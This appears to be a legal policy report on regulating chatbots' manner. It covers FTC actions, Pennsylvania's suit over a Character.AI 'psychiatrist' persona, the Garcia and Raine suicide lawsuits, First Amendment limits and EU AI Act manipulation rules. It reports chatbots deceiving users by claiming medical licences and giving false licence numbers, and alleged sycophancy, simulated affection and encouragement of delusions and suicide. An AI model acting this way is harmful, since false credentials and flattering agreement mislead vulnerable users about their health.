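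The FTC's best-known mental health cases were about data and billing. BetterHelp sells online counselling with human therapists. In 2023 the FTC accused it of promising to keep customers' health information private and then sharing it with Facebook, Snapchat and other firms for advertising. BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million and to stop sharing health data for advertising, without admitting wrongdoing. In 2024 the FTC made similar accusations against Cerebral, an online mental health treatment provider, over the data of nearly 3.2 million people. It also accused Cerebral of making subscriptions hard to cancel. Cerebral agreed to pay more than $7 million and to accept limits on using health data in advertising.

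The services' manner was at most background in both cases. A reassuring sign-up questionnaire may have helped BetterHelp collect sensitive answers, but the FTC would have had the same case if the questionnaire had been curt. These cases were also easier to prove than a case about tone would be, because investigators could compare a written privacy promise with what the company did with the data, whereas no company promises users a limit on flattery.

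### What the FTC has asked chatbot companies

The American Psychological Association and the Consumer Federation of America had asked the FTC to investigate chatbots that pose as therapists. In September 2025 the agency ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. It was concerned that chatbots can mimic human emotions and intentions, which may lead children and teenagers to trust them and form relationships with them. The agency asked how the companies develop and approve characters, how they make money from engagement, and how they test for harm before and after release. Asking this comes close to treating persona as a safety matter. But the agency issued the orders under its power to conduct studies, so it did not accuse any company of breaking the law, and it focused on minors.

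The FTC's 2026 investigation has a weaker connection to manner. On 14 October the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents about safety incidents, according to an Axios report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026). Sycophancy could count as a safety incident, since OpenAI once withdrew a model update because of it, but no public account of the demands makes that connection.

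### Characters that claim to be doctors

Pennsylvania has brought the clearest persona case, and it relies on a medical licensing law rather than an AI law. Under the state's Medical Practice Act, no one without a licence may practise medicine or "hold forth as authorized" to do so, for example by using a doctor's title. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes how one of its investigators opened a free Character.AI account and searched for "psychiatry". He chose "Emilie", whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." By mid-April 2026, users had interacted with this character about 45,500 times.

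The investigator wrote that he felt sad, empty, unmotivated and tired all the time. "Emilie" mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked if it could assess whether medication might help, the character replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". It claimed to have studied medicine at Imperial College London and practised for seven years. It also claimed to be licensed in Pennsylvania and gave an invalid licence number.

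Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, on 1 May 2026. Its only claim is that the company practised medicine unlawfully through its AI system. The state doesn't have to show that anyone was hurt, and the court must order the company to stop if it finds unlawful practice. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI* adds that the state wants a preliminary injunction, which would stop the conduct while the case continues.

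Pennsylvania's claim does not depend on tone. A curt "Emilie" with the same title and licence number would be just as unlawful. An equally sympathetic character that claimed no profession might be lawful under this Act, unless a court decided that offering to assess a patient for medication counted as practising medicine.

The central question in the case is whether the company is practising medicine through its software. Associated Press' *Pennsylvania sues AI company* (2026) describes the alternative as a chatbot merely regurgitating material from the internet. The law firm Dechert notes that a user created "Emilie", so the company can argue that it never chose the title. It can also argue that its site offers fiction, and that the investigator had set up a character of his own before he began to chat. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When an AI chatbot calls itself a doctor* (2026)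 presents the issue as whether role-play can become conduct that the state regulates as medicine. Pennsylvania's best evidence is the licence number, because someone who asks whether a doctor is licensed in his own state wants a factual answer, and the one the chatbot gave was false.

No ruling on the injunction appears to have been published by December 2026. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in October, which normally pauses lawsuits against a company. That pause generally doesn't apply to a government's suit to enforce a safety law, so Pennsylvania can probably continue its case.

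A win would directly affect only Character.AI. White (2026) reports in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* that Spotlight PA journalists repeated the investigator's test on other companion and role-play sites. They chose or created a doctor character, described invented symptoms and asked for a diagnosis. Characters on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI all supplied false Pennsylvania licence numbers when prompted. The journalists were looking for this behaviour, so the test doesn't show how often ordinary users encounter it, but the problem is evidently not limited to Character.AI.

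Texas's attorney general, Ken Paxton, began investigating Meta AI Studio and Character.AI on 18 August 2025 for "misleadingly marketing themselves as mental health tools", according to Griesser's *Your AI therapist might be illegal soon*. The investigation again concerned a suspected false claim about what the chatbots are, this time under consumer protection law. It has no known outcome for either company's therapy characters.

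Texas had already settled a case over the accuracy of generative AI in health care. In 2024 Pieces Technologies, which sells hospitals software that summarises patients' records, agreed to describe its products' accuracy more carefully after the state called its advertised error rates misleading. The company denied wrongdoing. Officials could check the advertised error rates, but a chatbot message such as "I'm here for you" contains no measurable claim.

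### The failed settlement with Character.AI

Several states investigated Character.AI after a mother's lawsuit in 2024 and negotiated with the company over changes to its product. They "could not reach agreement" before the company filed for bankruptcy, according to a court notice quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Only Kentucky's attorney general had sued by then, bringing an enforcement action against the company and its founders in January 2026. The claims in that case are still allegations.

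In a notice of 14 October 2026, 40 attorneys general asked anyone who buys the business to remove characters that present themselves as therapists, doctors or lawyers, and to stop making misleading claims about safety and about whether characters are human. They also asked for better age checks, crisis safeguards and privacy protections. None of the reported conditions would limit flattery or declarations of affection, so a new owner could meet them with characters that do both as much as before.

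The company had already stopped users it identifies as minors from having open-ended chats. The states object that a buyer could reverse this voluntary change and that users can get around it. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) also expresses concern about the sale of private conversations about users' mental health. By the time Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* was published, 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the sale of user data. The most active dispute over Character.AI, like the BetterHelp case, is therefore about what a company may do with what people confide in it.

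### State suits against OpenAI

State officials addressed sycophancy directly in December 2025, when 42 attorneys general wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Character Technologies. They asked for safeguards, including testing models for sycophantic and delusional outputs before release and allowing independent audits. This is the clearest request by American officials for companies to test their chatbots' manner, but the letter can't compel them to comply.

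Ten states have since sued OpenAI: Florida in June 2026, eight more on 14 October, and Texas on 23 October. But fewer than ten officials reached the same view independently. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) found in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight states share lawyers and that their complaints have long passages in common. Florida's complaint, quoted in EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), calls ChatGPT a tool that "feigns human compassion" to collect minors' data. Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton's office used almost the same sentence in its announcement four months later.

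The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of advertising ChatGPT as safe when it was not, citing dangerous medical advice and encouragement of delusions and suicide. They also cite sycophancy and simulated emotion as evidence that the company manipulates users to increase engagement and make them dependent. The states could win their suits without this evidence about manner if they proved that OpenAI had made false safety claims. OpenAI has replied that its protections for different age groups lead the industry.

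Texas comes closer to treating a chatbot's manner as the violation itself. Bot Mutiny reports that the state alleges, among other things, that ChatGPT "falsely represents itself as having human emotions and characteristics" to gain users' trust and keep them engaged. The state relies on its law against deceptive trade practices, which carries penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. A judge could uphold this allegation even if everything ChatGPT said about health was correct.

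A claim of unfairness may suit simulated emotion better than a claim of deception, because unfairness concerns injury and doesn't require a false belief. A user can know that ChatGPT has no feelings and still respond to a reply like "That breaks my heart." In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, flattery swayed people just as much when they believed an AI had written it. If people aren't fooled, OpenAI can argue that it deceived nobody.

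Texas also asks the court to bar OpenAI from offering any new model to Texas users until a court-approved outside evaluator "has reviewed its safety guardrails and approved its release". A judge would then be requiring a test before release without any new statute. Whether the test would cover tone depends on what counts as a guardrail. No court has ruled on any of the ten suits, and Texas's has a political background. Klibanoff (2026), in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*, notes that OpenAI competes with Elon Musk, who was funding Paxton's campaign for the US Senate.

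### What a design defect claim must prove

Families and injured users can't enforce licensing laws, so many of them use product liability, the law that makes manufacturers pay for injuries from faulty goods. In a *design defect* claim, the plaintiff argues that every copy of the product is dangerous because of how the company designed it. The details vary by state, but the plaintiff generally has to establish three things:

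1. The chatbot is a product, as opposed to a service or a set of ideas.
2. Its design was defective when the company released it.
3. The defect caused the injury.

Courts mainly judge a design in two ways. They may ask whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use, or they may weigh the design's risks against its benefits, usually by considering whether a safer design was feasible. In Texas, the plaintiff must prove that a safer alternative existed. Plaintiffs have an easier task in California, where the company may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks once they show that the design caused the injury.

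A plaintiff might claim that a chatbot was defective because it agreed with distressed users. She could argue that nobody expects a medical answer to change because the person asking is sad. To show that a safer design was feasible, she could cite the FIGS prompt that reduced sycophancy without making models colder. The company would reply that researchers published the prompt after her injury, and that a friendly manner helps many people. She would still have to connect the chatbot's agreement to her injury. Her conversation logs would probably matter more for that than the trials of warm chatbots, because average results can't show what happened to her.

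### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders, Google and Alphabet in a Florida federal court in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that the app was defective and caused his death, and also sued for negligence and deceptive trade practices. The chatbots' manner is central to her account. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, she alleged that the app "misrepresents itself as a real person" and as a lover. The Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study*, which presents the family's side, calls the chatbots' human-like design the app's most prominent feature and quotes the slogan "AI that feels alive".

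The defendants argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred all the claims, and that the app was not a product. Google added that it had neither made nor distributed the app. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed but dismissed a claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress. She also declined to rule at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech (see the next section).

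Conway's ruling on product liability matters most for tone. She held that the app was a product where the claims concerned defects in the app rather than "ideas or expressions within the app". Her examples of alleged defects were missing age checks and missing tools for reporting problems. According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, she accepted that what characters wrote might have harmed the boy, but reasoned that those exchanges "were only possible because of the alleged design defects".

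Her distinction works well for an age check but is hard to apply to flattery. A sentence such as "Nobody understands you like I do" is expression, while a training process that rewards a model whenever users like such sentences is a design choice. A plaintiff who complains about tone would do better to challenge the training, the system prompt or the memory feature than the worst message in the log. The company would answer that the training is harmful only because of the sentences it leads to, so the claim is still about expression. Conway didn't have to resolve this, because Garcia had also complained about features that contain no speech.

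Both sides said they found some encouragement in the order. A Character.AI spokesperson told Futurism that the court was not ready to rule on all of the company's arguments. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, suggests that early victories like Garcia's may give plaintiffs "false hope", but also considers the opposite possibility, that such suits could destroy the AI industry.

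No trial tested either prediction. The parties agreed to settle in principle in January 2026, and on 15 October Garcia dismissed the case "with prejudice", meaning that she can't bring it again. Moen found no settlement terms on the court's docket, so it isn't public whether the company promised to change how its characters talk. Three other families' suits against the same defendants ended the same month. The New York family's notice describes a "global settlement" with numerous claimants. Those suits included allegations that chatbots had manipulated and isolated children, and no judge will now decide whether that happened.

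### Raine v. OpenAI

In *Raine*, the alleged defects mostly concern the chatbot's manner. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a San Francisco court in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They claim that GPT-4o was defectively designed and that OpenAI was negligent and failed to warn users. Their complaint lists features they say were designed to create psychological dependence: a memory that stored personal details, human-like expressions of empathy, heightened sycophancy, a tendency to prolong conversations, and constant availability. They quote a reply in which ChatGPT told Adam that it had seen his darkest thoughts and was "still your friend".

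The Raines also allege that ChatGPT gave their son Adam information about methods of suicide. That would be a failure of safeguards, and dangerous in any tone. If a jury found for the family on that ground alone, the verdict would do little to establish whether simulated empathy is a defect. The family connects the two issues by arguing that the chatbot's friendly manner kept Adam talking to it and away from people who might have helped him.

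OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025. It attributed the death to Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT and said its terms barred minors from using the product without a parent's consent. It also said that ChatGPT had told him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had had suicidal thoughts long before he used it. The referrals matter more to the claim about safeguards than to the claim about manner, because a chatbot can recommend a crisis line and still present itself as the only friend who understands. Adam's earlier history is a bigger problem for the family, who have to prove that ChatGPT's design contributed to his death.

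OpenAI released the sycophantic update to GPT-4o two weeks after Adam died, so it can't have affected him. His family has to show that earlier versions were already too sycophantic. OpenAI's public explanation of the update may still help people injured after April 2025, because the company can hardly claim that it could not have foreseen the danger to them.

Going by Moen's count, *Raine* had produced no finding of liability by late October 2026, and no verdict appears to have followed by December. A California court has grouped many similar suits against OpenAI into a coordinated proceeding, No. 5431, so one judge's view of whether a chatbot's manner can be a defect could affect many families. Four more people sued in San Francisco on 14 October, and their lawyers expect those cases to join the coordinated proceeding.

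### Suits about illness and medical advice

Several newer lawsuits deal more closely with chatbots that give patients agreeable but dangerous replies. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) describes a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that GPT-4o encouraged his manic thinking and behaviour. Sycophancy is central to the case because the chatbot allegedly agreed with thinking that was a symptom of his illness. To win, he would have to distinguish the chatbot's influence from the effects of the illness, which can cause mania on its own.

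A North Carolina couple are suing Google for product liability over Gemini, which their 13-year-old daughter used on a school laptop. They allege that it drew her into a "life-threatening obsession" and coached her in planning suicide, according to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*. A school tool is not sold as a companion, so the case may show whether a court expects a developer to foresee such attachment to a general-purpose chatbot. OpenAI has raised a related defence in a suit over a shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

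Only one of these suits clearly combines a chatbot's tone with wrong medical information. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports that a Florida pastor sued in a California state court, alleging that ChatGPT gave him inaccurate advice, "often couched with spiritual guidance", and that he put off care until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. If the advice was wrong, he may not need to prove that its religious tone mattered, but the tone could help explain why he believed the advice and put off care. Testing the chatbot's accuracy in both plain and religious language could help show whether the tone also made the advice worse.

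## Can US states lawfully restrict how a chatbot speaks?

States can almost certainly forbid a chatbot from claiming a medical licence it doesn't have, but courts may strike down a ban on excessive warmth. The First Amendment bars federal and state governments from restricting speech without strong reasons, and a rule on tone restricts the words a chatbot can use. An official would have to judge what "You're the bravest person I know" expresses to decide whether it breaks a ban on flattery.

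Courts call such a rule *content-based* and normally apply *strict scrutiny*, a test few rules pass. The state must prove that the rule is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. Judges are even more suspicious of *viewpoint discrimination*, where a law permits one opinion on a subject and forbids its opposite.

### Ways around strict scrutiny

States may punish fraud and misleading advertising, and rules on the identity a chatbot claims fit best within that power. A company whose character gives a patient an invalid licence number has a weak free speech defence. But not every lie is fraud, and in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals. A ban on chatbots ever claiming to be human, even in an obvious story, is therefore more vulnerable to a free speech challenge than a ban on claims that patients rely on.

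Courts review a disclosure law more leniently if it only requires a company to state factual, uncontroversial information about what it sells, such as the fact that the user is talking to an AI.

States also regulate professional conduct, and a rule aimed at conduct may affect speech incidentally. The bans on offering therapy without a licensed human rely on this idea.

Product safety law is well suited to regulating how accurate a chatbot is when it uses a given tone, because a state can require a company to test its chatbot without banning anything it says. Holding companies liable for wrong answers is harder. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court refused to hold a publisher liable to two people who ate poisonous mushrooms after consulting its encyclopedia. The court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products.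 A chatbot that tells a particular patient how to taper a particular drug is arguably more like a chart than an encyclopedia.

Emotional conduct fits none of these categories well. A state would probably call flattery a hazardous design feature, but the feature consists of sentences.

### Is a chatbot's output speech at all?

If a chatbot's output isn't speech, a state doesn't need any of these categories to restrict it. In *Garcia*, the suit over a teenager's death, Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment barred the claims. Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) reports that the defendants compared their characters to the computer-controlled characters in video games, which courts protect. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway said she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage".

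According to Mondaq's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment?*, Conway wanted to know specifically how the app resembled protected media, because a general resemblance was not enough. She wasn't convinced that anyone speaks through a chatbot the way people speak to players through video game characters. She put off deciding whether the chatbot's output is expressive.

According to the Free Speech Center, Conway also let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. This could help companies a good deal. If adults have a right to hear a chatbot's affectionate replies, a ban on affection might violate it even if no person composed the replies. A post on Eric Goldman's blog calls the reasoning odd, because the defendants were not the listeners and it was unclear whether they claimed to be the publishers.

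The order doesn't bind other courts, and the parties settled before an appeals court could review it. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page by the free speech group FIRE, calls the judge's analysis cursory. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also criticises it, arguing that a character that answers and questions a user in words is engaged in speech. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reports one expert's warning that, if chatbot output isn't protected, a government could forbid chatbots from recognising more than two genders.

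If chatbot output had no First Amendment protection, a legislature could dictate a chatbot's politics as freely as it regulates seat belts. America First Policy Institute's *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment* makes a narrower argument for the states, that a government may restrict a digital product or service if it may restrict the real-world equivalent. But the real-world equivalent of a companion chatbot is a friend, and no state regulates how warmly friends talk. Courts will probably give chatbot output some protection, and the dispute will then be about how much.

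### What *Chiles v. Salazar* changed

*Chiles v. Salazar*, which the Supreme Court decided on 31 March 2026, concerns human therapists but bears directly on rules about therapeutic conversation. Colorado had banned licensed counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, while allowing them to offer acceptance and support. Kaley Chiles, a counsellor who uses only talk, challenged the law as it applied to her.

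The Court held, by eight votes to one, that the law regulated her speech based on viewpoint and that the lower courts had reviewed it too leniently. Colorado had argued that talk therapy is a treatment and therefore conduct. Justice Neil Gorsuch answered that speech doesn't become conduct because a state calls it a treatment. The Court sent the case back for stricter review but left the law in place for physical techniques such as electric shocks.

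NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, concludes from the opinion that states can no longer escape review by relabelling speech as conduct. The same objection would apply to a law that calls flattery a "design feature". But the opinion leaves room for laws that restrict expression for reasons unrelated to its content. It gives the example of a ban on outdoor fires, which a city can enforce against someone burning a flag. California's daily time limit for children resembles the fire ban because it applies whatever the chatbot says.

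The ruling could help either side in a dispute over a ban on AI therapy. Gorsuch wrote that licensing laws have traditionally set the qualifications for entering a profession, and Illinois can argue that its ban does this by requiring a licensed professional to conduct therapy. But he also noted that the first state bill to license counsellors apparently dates only from 1976, which is too recent to establish a long tradition. A company could use that remark to question whether a state may require a licence for talk alone.

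Lawsuits by injured users are less vulnerable after *Chiles* than state rules on what a chatbot may say. The Court distinguished Colorado's law from malpractice claims, in which a patient must prove that a breach of duty caused an injury. That requirement limits how much speech malpractice claims can punish, whereas Colorado could punish a counsellor for expressing a view even if nobody was hurt. If a user proves that a chatbot's advice injured her, her case is closer to a malpractice claim than to a regulator's fine for one flattering sentence.

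Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, wrote separately that a law that restricts speech by content but not by viewpoint would raise "a different and more difficult question". She suggested that such laws may deserve less rigorous review in doctors' and counsellors' offices, where medical care typically involves speech. It is debatable whether a ban on flattery is viewpoint-neutral. Such a ban favours no side on any public issue, but it allows a chatbot to tell a teenager that her poem is dull and not that it is a masterpiece.

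New York's rule against encouraging minors not to seek professional help is more clearly one-sided, because a chatbot may recommend a psychiatrist but not advise against seeing one. This makes it one of the easiest bans to challenge as viewpoint discrimination, even though it is the one most likely to prevent a medical injury. New York would have to argue that keeping children in care is a compelling interest and that the rule is narrow enough to satisfy strict scrutiny.

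Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the lone dissenter, would have let states restrict harmful treatments even when they consist of words. Bloomberg Government's *Conversion Therapy Ruling Radically Upends Professional Standards* argues that the decision sharply reduces the authority to enforce standards for professional advice. States defending chatbot laws still have one argument that Colorado lacked, because the Court described a right of "every individual" to decide how best to speak, and no individual decides how a chatbot words a reply.

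### Challenges in 2026

As of December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on a free speech challenge to a state's AI therapy or companion chatbot law. The strictest bans on emotional conduct have not yet taken effect, so companies have had little reason to sue quickly. Decisions on other AI and social media laws give some guidance.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued Minnesota in July over a ban on AI tools that make fake nude images. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the court refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. xAI has appealed. The court said little about speech, but chatbot companies risk a similar refusal if they wait to sue until New York's and Oregon's bans are about to start.

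Laws requiring notices that state a plain fact have done well in court. White & Case's *AI meets the gavel* reports that a federal court in New York dismissed a challenge to a law requiring businesses to disclose when an algorithm sets a personalised price. The firm reads this and another ruling as a sign that courts will treat AI disclosure duties as regulation of commercial speech, which receives less protection. The question is still open, as Lawfare says a challenge to California's AB 2013, an AI transparency law, depends on which level of review applies.

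Health warnings are legally riskier for states than notices that a chatbot is AI. NetChoice (2026) sued Minnesota in April over mental health warnings on social media, arguing that the state was compelling websites to speak. In November it sued New York over a similar law, and Foster (2026), in *NetChoice Sues New York*, describes the warnings as "state-scripted". Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law* reports that a court had already blocked a comparable measure in Colorado. California's first companion law requires both a notice that the chatbot is AI and a statement that companions may not suit some minors. The notice is safer because nobody disputes that a chatbot is software, whereas companies do dispute that social media harms mental health.

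Laws that protect minors have a mixed record in court. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because the research showed only a correlation with aggression. But in June 2026 a federal appeals court upheld an Ohio law restricting minors' use of social media. Mike Masnick of the technology site Techdirt described the ruling as a victory for moral panic over the First Amendment. The ruling suggests that at least some judges will accept a state's account of harm to children.

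Under *Brown*, a state defending a flattery ban would need good evidence. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues randomised flattery and measured its effects, so they show more than a correlation. But both these experiments and the UK trial on attachment tested adults, while the bans protect minors.

### Can federal law displace the state rules?

Federal law overrides conflicting state law, which lawyers call *pre-emption*. Congress can pre-empt state law by statute, and a federal agency can if Congress has given it the power, but a president can't do it by executive order alone.

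President Donald Trump's executive order of December 2025 works indirectly. Baker Botts' *AI Chatbot Regulation* explains that the order told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. In February 2026 the White House also wrote to Utah legislators about a pending AI transparency measure, calling it "an unfixable bill". The order asks for a national law that would override state rules, but says that law should spare state laws on child safety. That exception would cover most companion chatbot bans if Congress followed it, but it doesn't restrain the task force.

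The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) reported in June that the Commerce Department was late with its evaluation of state laws. The delay had held up the Federal Communications Commission's consideration of a national disclosure standard for AI models. The FTC was also more than two months late with a statement on when its authority over deception pre-empts state law. That part of the order covers state laws that make models alter truthful output, and a rule against flattery hardly fits that description.

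The task force's first case concerned Colorado's law on discrimination by algorithms, so it sets no precedent on how a chatbot speaks. xAI sued on 9 April, and the Justice Department joined two weeks later. The Washington Legal Foundation counts the result as a win for the department. Sequeira (2026) reports in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that Colorado had repealed the law by July, when the administration's next proposal singled it out.

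Despite Trump's order, states were increasingly regulating AI six months later, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *States Step In Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids* counts 464 bills on chatbot safeguards and AI in health care since 2025.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed overriding state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). But by December, none of the three major proposals on advanced AI, including one by Trahan, would override stronger state laws, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the midterm elections, although the new Congress could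 still pass a federal standard.

### Would FDA authorisation block state rules?

FDA authorisation could block some state rules, but only for chatbots that are medical devices. Federal law forbids states from setting device safety requirements that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. How much this protects a company depends on how the FDA reviewed the product.

In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a patient sued over a catheter that burst during surgery. The catheter had passed premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review. The Supreme Court barred the suit because a verdict for the patient would in effect have required a different design. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court had allowed a suit over a pacemaker that the FDA had cleared because it resembled earlier devices.

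The De Novo route, which a therapy chatbot would probably take, falls between these cases. The company could argue that the FDA's special controls override state requirements on the same matter. For example, if the FDA required a depression chatbot to correct 95% of false beliefs about medication, a state might not be able to demand 99%. If the controls didn't mention tone, New York's flattery ban would probably still apply.

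FDA regulations leave the licensing of health professions to the states, which would help Illinois defend its ban on AI therapy. Wellness apps and general-purpose chatbots have no FDA authorisation, so their makers can't argue that it overrides state law.

### Which rules are safest?

The table runs roughly from the safest rule to the most exposed.

| Rule | State's best argument | Company's best argument |
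|---|---|---|
| No false claim to hold a medical licence | The claim misleads patients, as fraud does | Users know the character is fictional |
| A notice that the chatbot is AI | It is a short, undisputed fact about a product | Frequent repetition interrupts protected speech |
| Accuracy tests in each tone before release | Testing forbids no sentence | Having to publish the results is compelled speech |
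| Time limits for minors | They apply whatever the chatbot says | They cut minors off from lawful speech |
| No therapy without a licensed professional | States set the qualifications for treating patients | The treatment is only talk |
| No excessive praise or flattery of minors | Protecting children is a compelling interest | Officials would decide which kind words are too kind |

Accuracy rules are legally riskier when they punish answers. A New York bill, S 5668, would let the state penalise misleading or harmful chatbot output that causes an injury, and FIRE attacks it as a "misinformation" law. A duty to test chatbots avoids most of that objection, especially if the state tests medical facts that doctors don't dispute.

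The states' strongest argument for a ban on excessive warmth is that it regulates a sales technique. A company that trains a chatbot to sound hurt when a child leaves is trying to keep a customer, and the child loses no idea or information if the chatbot stops doing this. The companies' strongest reply is that tone is part of what a speaker expresses, and that a vague ban will make chatbots cold even when a child needs comfort. Under the law as of December 2026, the companies have the stronger argument, because *Chiles* makes it a weak defence to label the restricted speech a "technique", and no statute defines how much praise is too much.

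A state could improve its chances of writing a lawful rule by regulating how companies build the chatbot. For example, it might bar companies from training companion chatbots for minors with rewards for keeping users in the conversation. An inspector could check compliance from the company's training records without judging whether any reply was too kind.

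## How do the EU, the UK and China regulate chatbot manner?

China regulates a chatbot's emotional conduct directly. The European Union and the United Kingdom regulate it mainly through medical device law, which applies only if the maker intends the chatbot for a medical purpose. The EU also bans harmful manipulation by AI, but the ban is hard to apply to a merely warm tone.

### When is a chatbot a medical device in the EU?

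The EU's Medical Device Regulation covers software that its maker intends for the diagnosis, prevention, monitoring, prediction, prognosis, treatment or alleviation of disease. The regulation's preamble excludes software for lifestyle and wellbeing, so most cases depend on the product's purpose, as they do in the United States. But the EU regulation defines that purpose by the maker's label, instructions, advertising and clinical evaluation, while the FDA may also consider the product's design. A character that behaves like a therapist in an app sold for relaxation is therefore probably weaker evidence of a medical purpose in the EU than in the United States.

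Rule 11 of the regulation sorts software into risk classes. Software that supplies information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa. It moves up to class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health, and to class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. *Digital Mental Health Technology*, from the UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, concludes that almost all mental health software that counts as a device will be at least class IIa under the EU rules. An independent body must assess products in class IIa or above before they are sold.

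A chatbot that advises depressed patients on their medication might belong in a higher class, because a wrong answer could kill someone. The class depends on what the patient might decide, so a gentle chatbot and a blunt one with the same purpose fall into the same class.

Under the EU's AI Act, a medical device that contains AI is *high-risk* if device law requires an outside body to assess it. A class IIa chatbot for depression is therefore high-risk, but the same software sold for relaxation usually isn't. The maker of a high-risk system must manage foreseeable risks to health, test for accuracy and design the system so that people can oversee it. The Act doesn't mention warmth or sycophancy, but its oversight provision does mention automation bias, and an assessor could reasonably ask whether a warm voice makes that bias worse.

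Emotion recognition can also make a wellness chatbot high-risk. The Act defines it as inferring emotions from biometric data, such as voice. A spoken coach that detects sadness in a user's voice would probably be high-risk, while a chatbot that infers it from typed words would not.

The high-risk rules don't apply yet. The EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates for high-risk systems, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) confirms that the Act's general starting date did not change.

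| AI Act rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to tell users that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk rules for stand-alone systems, including emotion recognition | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for AI in medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The amendments also added two prohibitions covering sexual images made without consent and child abuse material, which don't affect how a chatbot speaks to its users. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* lists them as starting on 2 December 2026.

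### Does EU law reach a warm but misleading tone?

The AI Act's ban on manipulation has four elements, and an authority has to establish all of them:

1. The system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
2. The technique aims to distort someone's behaviour, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. The person makes a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
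4. The decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

A chatbot might tell a patient on antidepressants, "You've been so brave, and you're right, you can stop the tablets tonight." Stopping suddenly could cause significant harm, but it would be harder to show that the reply changed the decision of someone who already wanted to stop. The first element, the use of a manipulative technique, would be harder still to show, because a company that trained its chatbot to sound friendly can say it never chose such a technique.

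The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the ban weaken that defence. Under them, a system can be manipulative even if nobody planned it, for instance because it learned to exploit the human ratings used in training. Sycophancy can arise in much the same way. The guidelines also allow a good deal of influence. In one example, a therapeutic chatbot steers people towards giving up smoking, and the Commission doesn't regard their temporary discomfort as significant harm. The Act's preamble likewise protects psychological treatment that follows the law and medical standards.

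A separate ban covers AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities, even without a manipulative technique. The vulnerability must come from age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Severe depression could count as a disability, but loneliness alone probably wouldn't qualify. Under either ban, an authority would have a plausible case against a company that trained its chatbot to make depressed users feel guilty for leaving and so kept them from treatment. It would have a weak case against a company whose friendly chatbot sometimes agreed with a user's dangerous mistake.

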